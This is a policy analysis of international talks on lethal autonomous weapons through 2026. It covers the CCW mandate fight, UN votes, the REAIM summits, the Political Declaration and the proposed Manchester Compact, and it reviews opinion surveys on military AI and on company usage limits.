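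In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles but could agree on little else. One principle was that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to autonomous weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* reports that both countries objected to naming human control as a critical issue for discussion. Reaching Critical Will is a disarmament organization that wants a treaty, but it has followed the talks closely for years.

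The parties hold a Review Conference about every five years. The 2021 conference told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). Campaigners at Stop Killer Robots said this fell "shockingly short" of what was necessary. The following summer, most delegations supported a draft report that covered many of the points a treaty would need. *Road to nowhere* (Acheson, 2022) describes the version they adopted at the end of the session as hollow.

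In 2023 the parties asked the group to go further and formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The instrument could therefore be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, wrote a draft and revised it over 30 days of formal meetings in three years. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of his text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025).

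Meanwhile, the convention's annual meetings were barely functioning. In 2024, Russia would accept the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted observers such as campaign groups, so delegates met informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). In 2025, delegates used a shortened format and skipped the general debate. The meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

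The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Delegates discussed it the next week, and the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* gives a machine-generated transcript. The report describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is, requires control and human judgement so that armies comply with the law, and lists ways to reduce risk and keep people accountable. France's delegate said it also separates systems that states should prohibit from those they should regulate.

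The Austrian delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. France listed subjects that still needed work, including legal reviews of weapons that an army modifies and limits on a system's ability to change the terms of its own mission. The second is among the most important, because if a drone can widen its own search area or target list, the person who launched it has not really chosen what it will attack.

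Even so, the American position had changed. In 2019 the United States objected to references to human control, but in September 2026 its delegate said the paragraphs on control and human judgement reflected "critical advances in our collective thinking". Twelve years of talks had at least given the United States and its critics a common vocabulary, though the United States accepted it in a non-binding report.

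### How many states wanted binding rules

More countries support a legally binding instrument than have said they want to start negotiating. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favor of such an instrument and about a dozen against. *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) put the number that had said they wanted to start negotiating at 76 in September. Of these, 70 were parties to the CCW, or 55% of its parties, which would be enough to win an ordinary vote.

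On 22 October, 50 states, including France, Germany, Italy and Brazil, called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the Guardian. Halfway through the November conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

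These numbers count something different from the 42 states of September 2025, so they are not evidence of a rapid rise. The 42 agreed to negotiate from one particular text, while some of the 98 may have wanted quite different rules. Most of the counts also come from groups that campaign for a treaty. They do show that a majority of the parties were supporters and that this was not enough.

### What happened to the word "negotiate"

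Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama made the most ambitious proposal, for 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol (an addition to the convention with its own binding rules) by the end of that year. They did not specify what the protocol would prohibit (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). On 23 October, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable, with 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

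The conference opened on 16 November with a dispute about who could speak. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reports that diplomats had expected Russia to object to the practice of letting observers, including the European Union, speak. Russia blocked the agenda, and delegates continued informally behind closed doors. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing NPR, reports that the United States proposed five more years of talks about optional guidelines.

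Early in the week, a clear majority backed Schialer's plan. The fullest account of how the plan then failed is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written for a newsletter by the advocacy group Lex International.

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate a "draft protocol" by 2028 |
| Evening of 19 November | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
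| Afternoon of 20 November | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would "specify" and "codify" existing law and add rules "where appropriate" |
| Night of 20 November | A plain "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then the same without the presumption |
| About 2:00 on 21 November | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
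| By 3:30 | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

Hardly anyone seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was, since the CCW is already a framework to which states have added five protocols on particular weapons. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept any negotiations. These details come from participants in a closed meeting, so who objected to which words is less certain than the texts themselves. It is less clear which words the United States opposed, although Løvold describes both countries as gradually weakening the text.

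According to Stanciuc, two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France asked for a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany for an "international instrument", though both had joined the October call for a negotiating mandate. Brazil, Ireland, Belgium and Austria conceded in the final hours. A Brazilian diplomat said they feared going home with nothing.

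### The Russian and American reasons

In September, Russia's delegate said that existing law applies fully to these weapons and that Russia saw no "convincing arguments" for new prohibitions or restrictions, according to the United Nations' English transcript. Russia expected autonomous weapons to reduce the harm that war does. The delegate said that human control is important, but that each state should decide its "specific forms and methods".

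The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, had asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that nobody can predict or control, and on those that target people. If the claim about harm turns out to be true, banning every autonomous weapon would lead to more deaths, but that is no argument against banning the ones that nobody can predict or control.

The point about existing law is also partly right. An army that sends a drone to a petrol station full of civilians is already disregarding existing law, and a new treaty would not make it more law-abiding. But a new rule might make violations easier to prove. Investigators now have to show what an attacker knew and intended, whereas if every armed drone were required to have a link to an operator, they could start by looking for an antenna in the wreckage.

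The United States said in September that the group needed more time. Its delegate wanted experts to explain in more detail how existing law applies, probably over several years and with subgroups for legal and technical questions. States would also voluntarily tell each other how they carry out their obligations. The delegate called this a confidence-building measure, a step that lowers the risk of misjudgement without limiting weapons. According to Bot Mutiny, the US government largely prefers to let each state impose its own controls.

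Some of these questions are hard, and negotiators who rushed a treaty could settle them badly. But the United States was asking for five more years after twelve years of talks, while setting up a command for autonomous warfare. By 2031, armies might have built their plans around these weapons, and governments are much more willing to give up a weapon before that happens.

India made a different argument for delay. Its delegate warned against stigmatising new technology and said that states live in "different security realities". China said little in September beyond supporting a mandate acceptable to everyone, which let it avoid siding with either the majority or the opponents.

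### What the new mandate allows

The experts are to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" under international humanitarian law and report in 2028. The decision does not say whether the instrument will be legally binding. Russia got what it wanted. Løvold concludes that the United States did too, but it had asked for five years and optional guidelines, and it got two years with the instrument's legal status undecided.

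The verb in the Geneva mandate may matter less than the fight over it suggests. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and in 2024 it adopted the treaty the committee had written. But that mandate specified a convention. The loss of "protocol" in Geneva was therefore more serious than the loss of the verb, because an "instrument" can be a treaty, a code of conduct or something in between.

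This mandate is a small advance on earlier ones. The group has moved from discussing questions to elaborating "possible measures", then "elements of an instrument", and now the instrument itself. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could be viewed less favourably. The Swiss foreign ministry, one of whose ambassadors had presided over the conference, welcomed a significant step forward in a statement reposted by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

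At that speed, a treaty could be many years away. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set a 2026 deadline, and the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, wanted binding rules within a year. Russia will have the same veto in 2028. If it objects to a protocol that year, as it objected to negotiating one in 2026, the parties will still have no protocol.

The CCW's history gives little reason for optimism. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) repeats the Guardian's statement that the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons for 30 years. That statement omits a 2003 protocol on clearing unexploded munitions after a war, but the protocol banned no weapons. The convention's last outright ban, on blinding lasers in 1995, required armies to give up very little.

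### The General Assembly

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly, which has 193 members, adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with the United States in favour and Russia against. A year later it adopted a similar resolution by 164 to 6, but this time the United States voted against. On 29 October 2026, according to Løvold, 163 countries voted for another. The number of votes in favour hardly changed in two years, even though the strongest military power had changed sides.

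Ukraine, Poland and the three Baltic states were among the 15 countries that abstained in 2024. They have more reason than most to fear a Russian attack, and several have since left the landmine treaty because of that threat.

These resolutions do not bind states, but they have led to meetings. The 2024 resolution resulted in two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, where all UN members could take part and discuss subjects beyond war, such as police use of autonomous weapons. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored a separate resolution on military AI in general. A follow-up to that resolution led to three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, where states could compare their policies but had no mandate to write rules.

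The nuclear powers were less cooperative when the General Assembly considered their own weapons. In late 2025 more than 110 states supported a resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems. The United States and Russia voted against it, although agreement ought to be easier to reach on this subject than on most.

### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea also started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The hosts choose whom to invite, and they did not invite Russia to the first summit. Each summit ended with a non-binding statement that governments could endorse.

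| | The Hague, February 2023 | Seoul, September 2024 | A Coruña, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Countries attending** | About 80 | More than 90 | 85 |
| **Countries endorsing** | About 60 | About 60 | 35 |
| **United States** | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| **China** | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The statement from The Hague was a general call to use military AI responsibly. The Seoul statement was a "blueprint" with more detail about human control and testing. In A Coruña, governments considered 20 principles on topics such as clear chains of command, risk assessments and training.

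Support fell as the texts became more specific, perhaps because governments like the idea of responsible AI more than the duties that come with it. A researcher at UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. But delegates also told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate, so the text may not have been the main obstacle, and three summits are too few to tell which explanation is right.

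China says it wants international rules, but it endorsed only the vaguest statement and not the two more detailed ones. American support lasted until the government changed in Washington.

### The Political Declaration

The United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy at the first REAIM summit. Governments that endorse it say they will review weapons for legality, test systems thoroughly, train the people who use them and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not.

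Like the UN texts, the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy became weaker during drafting. The February 2023 version said that states should keep humans in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons. The version that other governments endorsed that November left this out.

The declaration is still a political commitment with no legal force, inspectors or penalties. It has no expiry date, so a new government can ignore it without renouncing it. It required little change from the United States, which wrote it, because many of its measures resemble Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon policy updated a few weeks before the launch. The declaration may have done more for smaller armies that had no policy on military AI and could borrow one, but this effect would be hard to detect from outside.

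### The United States and China on nuclear weapons

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the clearest understanding on military AI between the two countries. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar commitment in 2022, so the new development was China's agreement.

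The statement took up only a few lines in the governments' accounts of the meeting. It did not define human control, mention software that advises a leader, or provide any way to verify compliance.

It probably changed neither country's plans, but officials who want to discuss early-warning software could now start from a sentence that both leaders accepted. A later leader who wanted an automatic launch system would have to explain why the country had changed its position.

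### Companies and the Manchester Compact

UNIDIR has also been working on a common framework for industry. If every large developer accepted the same limits, customers could not switch from a strict developer to a lenient one.

UNIDIR cannot make companies accept a framework or stop a government from punishing those that do. An American firm that accepted limits stricter than the Pentagon's "any lawful use" terms could face the same trouble as Anthropic. Companies would more easily accept a framework about testing, record-keeping and reporting faults than one about which uses to refuse.

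On 30 November 2026, nine days after the Geneva talks ended, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a broader international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, and independent checks would go further than anything in the REAIM statements. But none of the four subjects is specifically military, and governments often exempt their armed forces from general rules on AI. The G20 also works by consensus. Britain's conduct in Geneva is awkward for the proposal, because Britain had not backed the October call for negotiations and was reportedly among the states resisting binding rules on weapons.

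### How the forums compare

| | Who takes part | Subject | Legal force | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CCW talks** | 128 parties, including the main military powers | Lethal autonomous weapons | Undecided until at least 2028 | None agreed |
| **General Assembly** | 193 states | Autonomous weapons, military AI, nuclear command | None | None |
| **REAIM** | Governments the hosts invite | All military AI | None | None |
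| **Political Declaration** | 58 states by late 2024, without China or Russia | All military AI | None | None |
| **US–China statement** | Two states | The decision to use nuclear weapons | None | None |
| **UNIDIR framework** | Companies | Industry practice | Voluntary | Depends on the companies |
| **Manchester Compact** | Proposed for the G20 | AI in general | Undecided | Independent checks proposed |

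The broadest texts require the least, and the only one that commits both the United States and China to anything specific covers a choice that neither wanted to give up. Armies appear to have abandoned few, if any, weapons because of these agreements. During the same years, Russia apparently began using autonomous drones, and the United States planned a whole command to use them.

The negotiations have still had some effect. Governments have had to write national policies to have something to say at these meetings, and some officers may follow those policies. The CCW group produced a description of autonomous weapons that the United States, Russia and China all accepted, and any future treaty would need one. These are preparations, and they will be useful only if states then restrain their military use of AI.

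### Leaving the consensus rule behind

Løvold argues that states serious about protecting people from these weapons must now negotiate elsewhere, as the landmine campaigners did in the 1990s. They could do this in several ways, some more far-reaching than others.

In September, Panama's delegate mentioned a route that would keep the issue inside the CCW. Under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of the parties can have the UN call a conference to consider a new protocol. The 70 parties that Human Rights Watch counted would be enough. But the conference would have to adopt the protocol in the same manner as the convention itself, which states adopted by consensus in 1980, so a single state might still be able to veto it.

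States can avoid a veto by taking a treaty to the General Assembly. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that worked by consensus. Five days later, its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. Russia has never joined, and the United States signed but did not ratify. China abstained in the vote and then joined in 2020. A great power can therefore join a treaty after initially staying out, at least where the treaty lets it continue most of what it did before.

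The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons is a more discouraging precedent. The General Assembly voted to start negotiations and 122 states adopted the text, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined. Autonomous weapons fall between these cases, because they are useful and spreading but no country's survival depends on them yet.

The usual objection to a treaty without the main military powers is that it would bind the countries that matter least. This objection is strong, because none of the seven countries that led the push for negotiations is a leading maker of autonomous weapons, and nobody would be safer if they gave up weapons they were not going to build. A treaty could even do some harm if it disarmed countries with aggressive neighbours, and the abstentions of Ukraine, Poland and the Baltic states suggest that they have considered this.

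However, the displacement argument is weaker against a small treaty than against a company. If Austria gives up autonomous weapons, Russia does not build more to make up for it. A small treaty would probably do a little good, unless its members became easier to attack.

A treaty could restrict its members' exports as well as their own armies by prohibiting the sale of autonomous weapons or their main components. France, Germany and Italy, which all joined the October call, have large arms industries. Buyers could turn to Turkey, Israel or China, as they did when the United States would not sell armed drones, but they might have to wait longer or accept worse products.

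Russia's behaviour is some evidence that a treaty would matter to states outside it. Every CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it, so Russia could have let the majority negotiate one and then declined to join. Instead, it spent a week blocking the negotiations. It may have feared that a treaty would make its weapons look illegitimate or embarrass its customers. It may also have been defending the consensus rule, which protects it on many other subjects.

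Some supporters of a treaty still want to keep the talks in the CCW. South Africa's delegate called for a negotiating mandate in September but warned against moving the talks elsewhere, because several sets of rules could deepen the divisions between states. South Korea and India also warned against fragmentation. Russia, which has a veto in the CCW and so a reason to keep the talks there, called discussion in other forums "counterproductive".

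The majority does not have to choose between the CCW group and a separate treaty before 2028. It could take part in the group while preparing the treaty, starting from the elements every party accepted in September and restoring the paragraphs that were removed. If Russia and the United States believed the others would leave, they might prefer a weak protocol they had helped to write. Without that threat, they can let the talks run on.

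The strength of the threat of a treaty depends on which countries support it. Mexico and New Zealand can write a good treaty, but it would affect far more weapons if France and Germany signed. When the majority's proposal ran into trouble in Geneva, France asked for a hybrid document and Germany for an instrument of some kind, so neither has yet shown that it would sign a treaty that its main ally rejects.

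## What surveys show about support for unilateral and shared limits

Governments that refuse to limit autonomous weapons often say they cannot hold back while their rivals go ahead. Many Americans seem to agree. In a spring 2025 Gallup survey of 3,128 US adults, 39% favoured developing AI-enabled weapons and 48% opposed it. Support rose to 53% in a scenario where another country was already working on them, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). *Adopting AI* (2023) reports a similar result from a 2018 survey, in which support rose from 30% to 45% if adversaries were developing such weapons.

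These polls can't show that news about a rival changes anyone's mind. Gallup appears to have asked the same people both questions, and someone who has just said no may take the second question as a hint to reconsider. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign each respondent one of two scenarios. The groups should then differ, on average, only in what they read, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the scenario caused the difference.

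### Whether rivals' weapons change minds

An early survey, Carpenter's *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (2013), reported widespread opposition. Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, tested experimentally how firm that opposition was. People who read nothing more about the weapons also tended to oppose them. Support was higher among people who read that other countries were developing the weapons or that the weapons would protect American troops.

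The result mattered because campaigners for a ban appeal to the "public conscience", a phrase in the laws of war. In *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), Carpenter objected that all the scenarios favoured the weapons. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), Horowitz replied that some respondents had read that the weapons were no more effective than others, but accepted that none had read that they were less effective. The experiment therefore showed that support could rise, but not how far it could fall. Its convenience sample also did not represent the whole country.

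*AI on the Battlefield?* revisited the question in a survey of 2,500 Americans after AI had become more familiar. Respondents were more willing to support lethal autonomous weapons after learning that rivals or allies were already developing them. The researchers attribute this to concern about security. But an ally's weapons pose little threat, so some respondents may simply have found the weapons more acceptable once other countries were building them.

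The researchers also found that hearing about a rival's programme made people keener to match it but did not affect their support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. These views are compatible, since a person can want to build a weapon until everyone agrees to stop. This position resembles the "we will stop if you do" strategy that did well in Han and colleagues' simulations.

These experiments show that unilateral restraint loses support when rivals arm. None of them told people that a rival had given up the weapons, so they don't show whether that would raise support. Respondents who read nothing about other countries may already have assumed that China was building the weapons. If so, the experiments understate how much a rival's weapons reduce support for restraint. People might also disbelieve a rival's promise to stop, because it would be hard to check.

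### What people object to

In January 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026, *Beyond Killer Robots*) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Taiwan and Finland. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 to 7. A system that destroys enemy units without human intervention was rated lowest in every country, but its average score was below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, where it was 3.89. The question used the term "defense system", and a weapon sent out to attack might have scored lower.

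Support for military AI was much higher among people who thought AI was good for society, and somewhat higher among hawkish people. People who believed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions supported the fully autonomous system less, but their support for military AI as a whole hardly differed from that of others.

People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what Jungherr and colleagues had expected. Perhaps they thought their country could not safely go without such a dangerous technology. Or they might simply have thought AI was important, and a survey taken at one moment can't separate these explanations. People with more confidence in international rules were also slightly more supportive, so many people evidently see no conflict between shared rules and military AI.

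An experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China gives better evidence about what changes people's views. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected support for autonomous weapons in similar ways in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall, but they also seem to respond to arguments about mistakes, which is mildly encouraging for a shared rule.

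### Company limits and a treaty

Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026), the most detailed poll on company limits, surveyed 1,976 US adults on 25 February, two days before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic. Two-thirds said that technology companies have a responsibility to limit how customers use their products, even if the government wants something else. Support was lower when the question mentioned a drawback, with 53% saying AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as autonomous weapons and 29% saying they should have to give the military full access.

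Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) reports a survey of 1,541 registered voters conducted in the second week of March, after the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. When asked what should happen if a company objects to a military use, 42% said the company should decide, 23% wanted a compromise and 17% said the military should be able to use the technology anyway. When the pollsters then described the dispute and named Hegseth, 47% sided with Anthropic and 31% with Hegseth.

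A treaty had broader support in the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), a survey of 1,202 adults. Respondents first received arguments for and against each proposal, which experts from both sides had reviewed. Of those surveyed, 74% wanted the United States to work for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with a UN agency to monitor and enforce it.

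| Position | Pollster | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Companies have a responsibility to set limits** | Morning Consult | 67% | 73% | 65% |
| **AI companies should be allowed to restrict military uses** | Morning Consult | 53% | 58% | 43% |
| **Anthropic is right, rather than Hegseth** | Change Research | 47% | 78% | 14% |
| **The US should work for a treaty** | Program for Public Consultation | 74% | 77% | 75% |

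Change Research says that support for Anthropic's position "holds across party lines", but 62% of Republicans sided with Hegseth. Republicans were much more evenly divided in the February poll, where 44% of those who had heard of the dispute called penalising the company necessary and 39% called it government overreach. Naming Hegseth probably pushed Republicans towards his side. But the two polls also asked different questions of different groups, with two weeks of news in between, so only an experiment could isolate the effect of his name.

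The Republican figures suggest that a shared limit can appeal to people who would reject one set by a single company. But respondents had to choose between Anthropic and a member of the president's cabinet, while on the treaty they were judging a proposal. Working for a treaty also doesn't commit the United States to anything until other countries agree, so people could support it without accepting any risk.

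Many Americans would also accept a unilateral limit on use. In the Morning Consult poll, 49% wanted the United States to research AI-controlled weapons but not deploy them, and another 13% opposed even the research. Only 21% wanted to develop and deploy them. However, 71% agreed that the country should research and develop such weapons to understand them and defend against enemies, even if it chose not to deploy them. Americans seem more willing to limit deployment than research and development.

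### What officers say about oversight

In Carpenter's 2013 poll, military personnel, veterans and people with family in the military opposed autonomous weapons more than the general public did, and active-duty troops opposed them most. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports newer data, though they date from October 2023. Officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges each read nine scenarios about a large war in which the army used a new AI system. Nine features of the system varied at random, including its accuracy, who regulated it and which other country had adopted it.

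International regulation raised officers' trust in the system by 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with no regulation. Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 compared with a system that kept some human control. Civilian deaths had a much larger effect, and the highest toll lowered trust by 0.31.

Officers trusted systems under US regulation almost as much as those under international regulation, which Lushenko emphasises. The average ratings were 0.66 and 0.67, and the difference was not significant. The officers wanted some oversight but did not clearly prefer a treaty to a national law, so an act of Congress might reassure them about as well.

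Officers' trust in the technology did not depend on whether China or Russia had adopted it. Lushenko measured whether officers expected a system to work reliably, so this result does not necessarily contrast with the public's views. An officer could distrust an unregulated weapon and still want it because China has one.

The sample was also small. *Trust but verify*, Lushenko's earlier account of the research for the Modern War Institute, says that it included nearly 100 officers and that they do not represent the US military. Lushenko also surveyed nearly 500 cadets training to become officers. They trusted AI more than the officers did and were more willing to accept inaccurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. The cadets may become more cautious with experience, or the next generation of officers may be less cautious than the current one.

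More recently, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed a wider group of more than 100 national security practitioners in *AI and the Future of National Security*. According to the foreword, the practitioners leaned towards caution over speed and would not prioritise general-purpose, highly autonomous systems. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, supported the survey.

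### AI researchers and technology workers

Surveys of the people who build AI are older. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports machine-learning researchers' views on colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons, surveillance for intelligence agencies, or military logistics. The researchers strongly opposed the work on weapons but objected much less to logistics. Like Anthropic, they objected more to particular uses than to the military as a customer. The survey predates armies' wide use of large language models, so researchers today may think differently.

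Recent evidence about technology workers comes mostly from open letters. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that employees of competing labs signed letters supporting Anthropic, and that more than 100 Google workers asked their chief scientist for similar limits on the company's Gemini model. The number of signatures doesn't show what share of the staff agreed. The Google letter was much smaller than the 2018 protest over Maven, and it did not keep the company off the Pentagon's classified networks.

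### Whom experts hold responsible

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries who should deal with AI risks in general. The study groups autonomous weapons with cyberattacks and biological weapons in one of its 24 categories. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

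After three rounds in late 2025, the experts assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Both groups received median ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 for most risks. Members of the public affected by AI were among the most vulnerable, but mostly scored 2 or 3 for responsibility.

Saeri and colleagues warn that developers and governments may weaken together. A developer that takes precautions can fall behind its competitors, which gives it a reason to press for weaker regulation or offer self-regulation instead. If it succeeds, the government is less able to step in when the developer cuts corners. The researchers inferred this link. The experts rated competition and governance failure as severe risks, but the researchers did not ask them whether one would lead to the other. The Anthropic dispute suggests another way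 both could weaken, because the government pressed the developer to drop its limits.

The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks by 2030 at 21%, or 12% if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. These estimates may be too high, because people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried than their colleagues. The study's responsibility scores can't show whether developers should act alone, because each score combined who could act, who should act and whose failure would contribute to the harm.

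### Public opinion and government policy

In the February poll, 56% of Americans had heard not much or nothing at all about the Anthropic dispute, and only 12% had heard a lot. Horowitz warned in 2016 that answers about unfamiliar weapons may be "non-attitudes", opinions that people form only because someone has asked. Such opinions can change quickly once politicians take sides. People were also unsure whom to trust on AI. The top choice, an independent scientific or ethics board, got just 22%, while the military and AI companies got 14% each.

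Governments often acted against public opinion even where it seemed clear. Before 2025, Ipsos conducted the main international polls on autonomous weapons for the campaign against them. Amnesty International, a member of the campaign, reported that 59% of respondents in Russia, 60% in China and 52% in the United States opposed the weapons. In a 2020 poll of nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries, three-quarters of those with a firm opinion were opposed, and opposition in Turkey reached 73%, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021). Yet Turkey and other states reportedly resisted binding rules in Geneva in 2026, and Russia blocked negotiations on them.

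Respondents in Russia and China may not have felt free to say what they thought, but public opinion and government policy also differ in the United States. In the Maryland survey, 74% of Americans supported work on a treaty. A few months later, their government voted against the UN resolution on autonomous weapons. Few people are likely to choose a party for its policy on these weapons, so a government can ignore even a large majority with little risk of losing votes.
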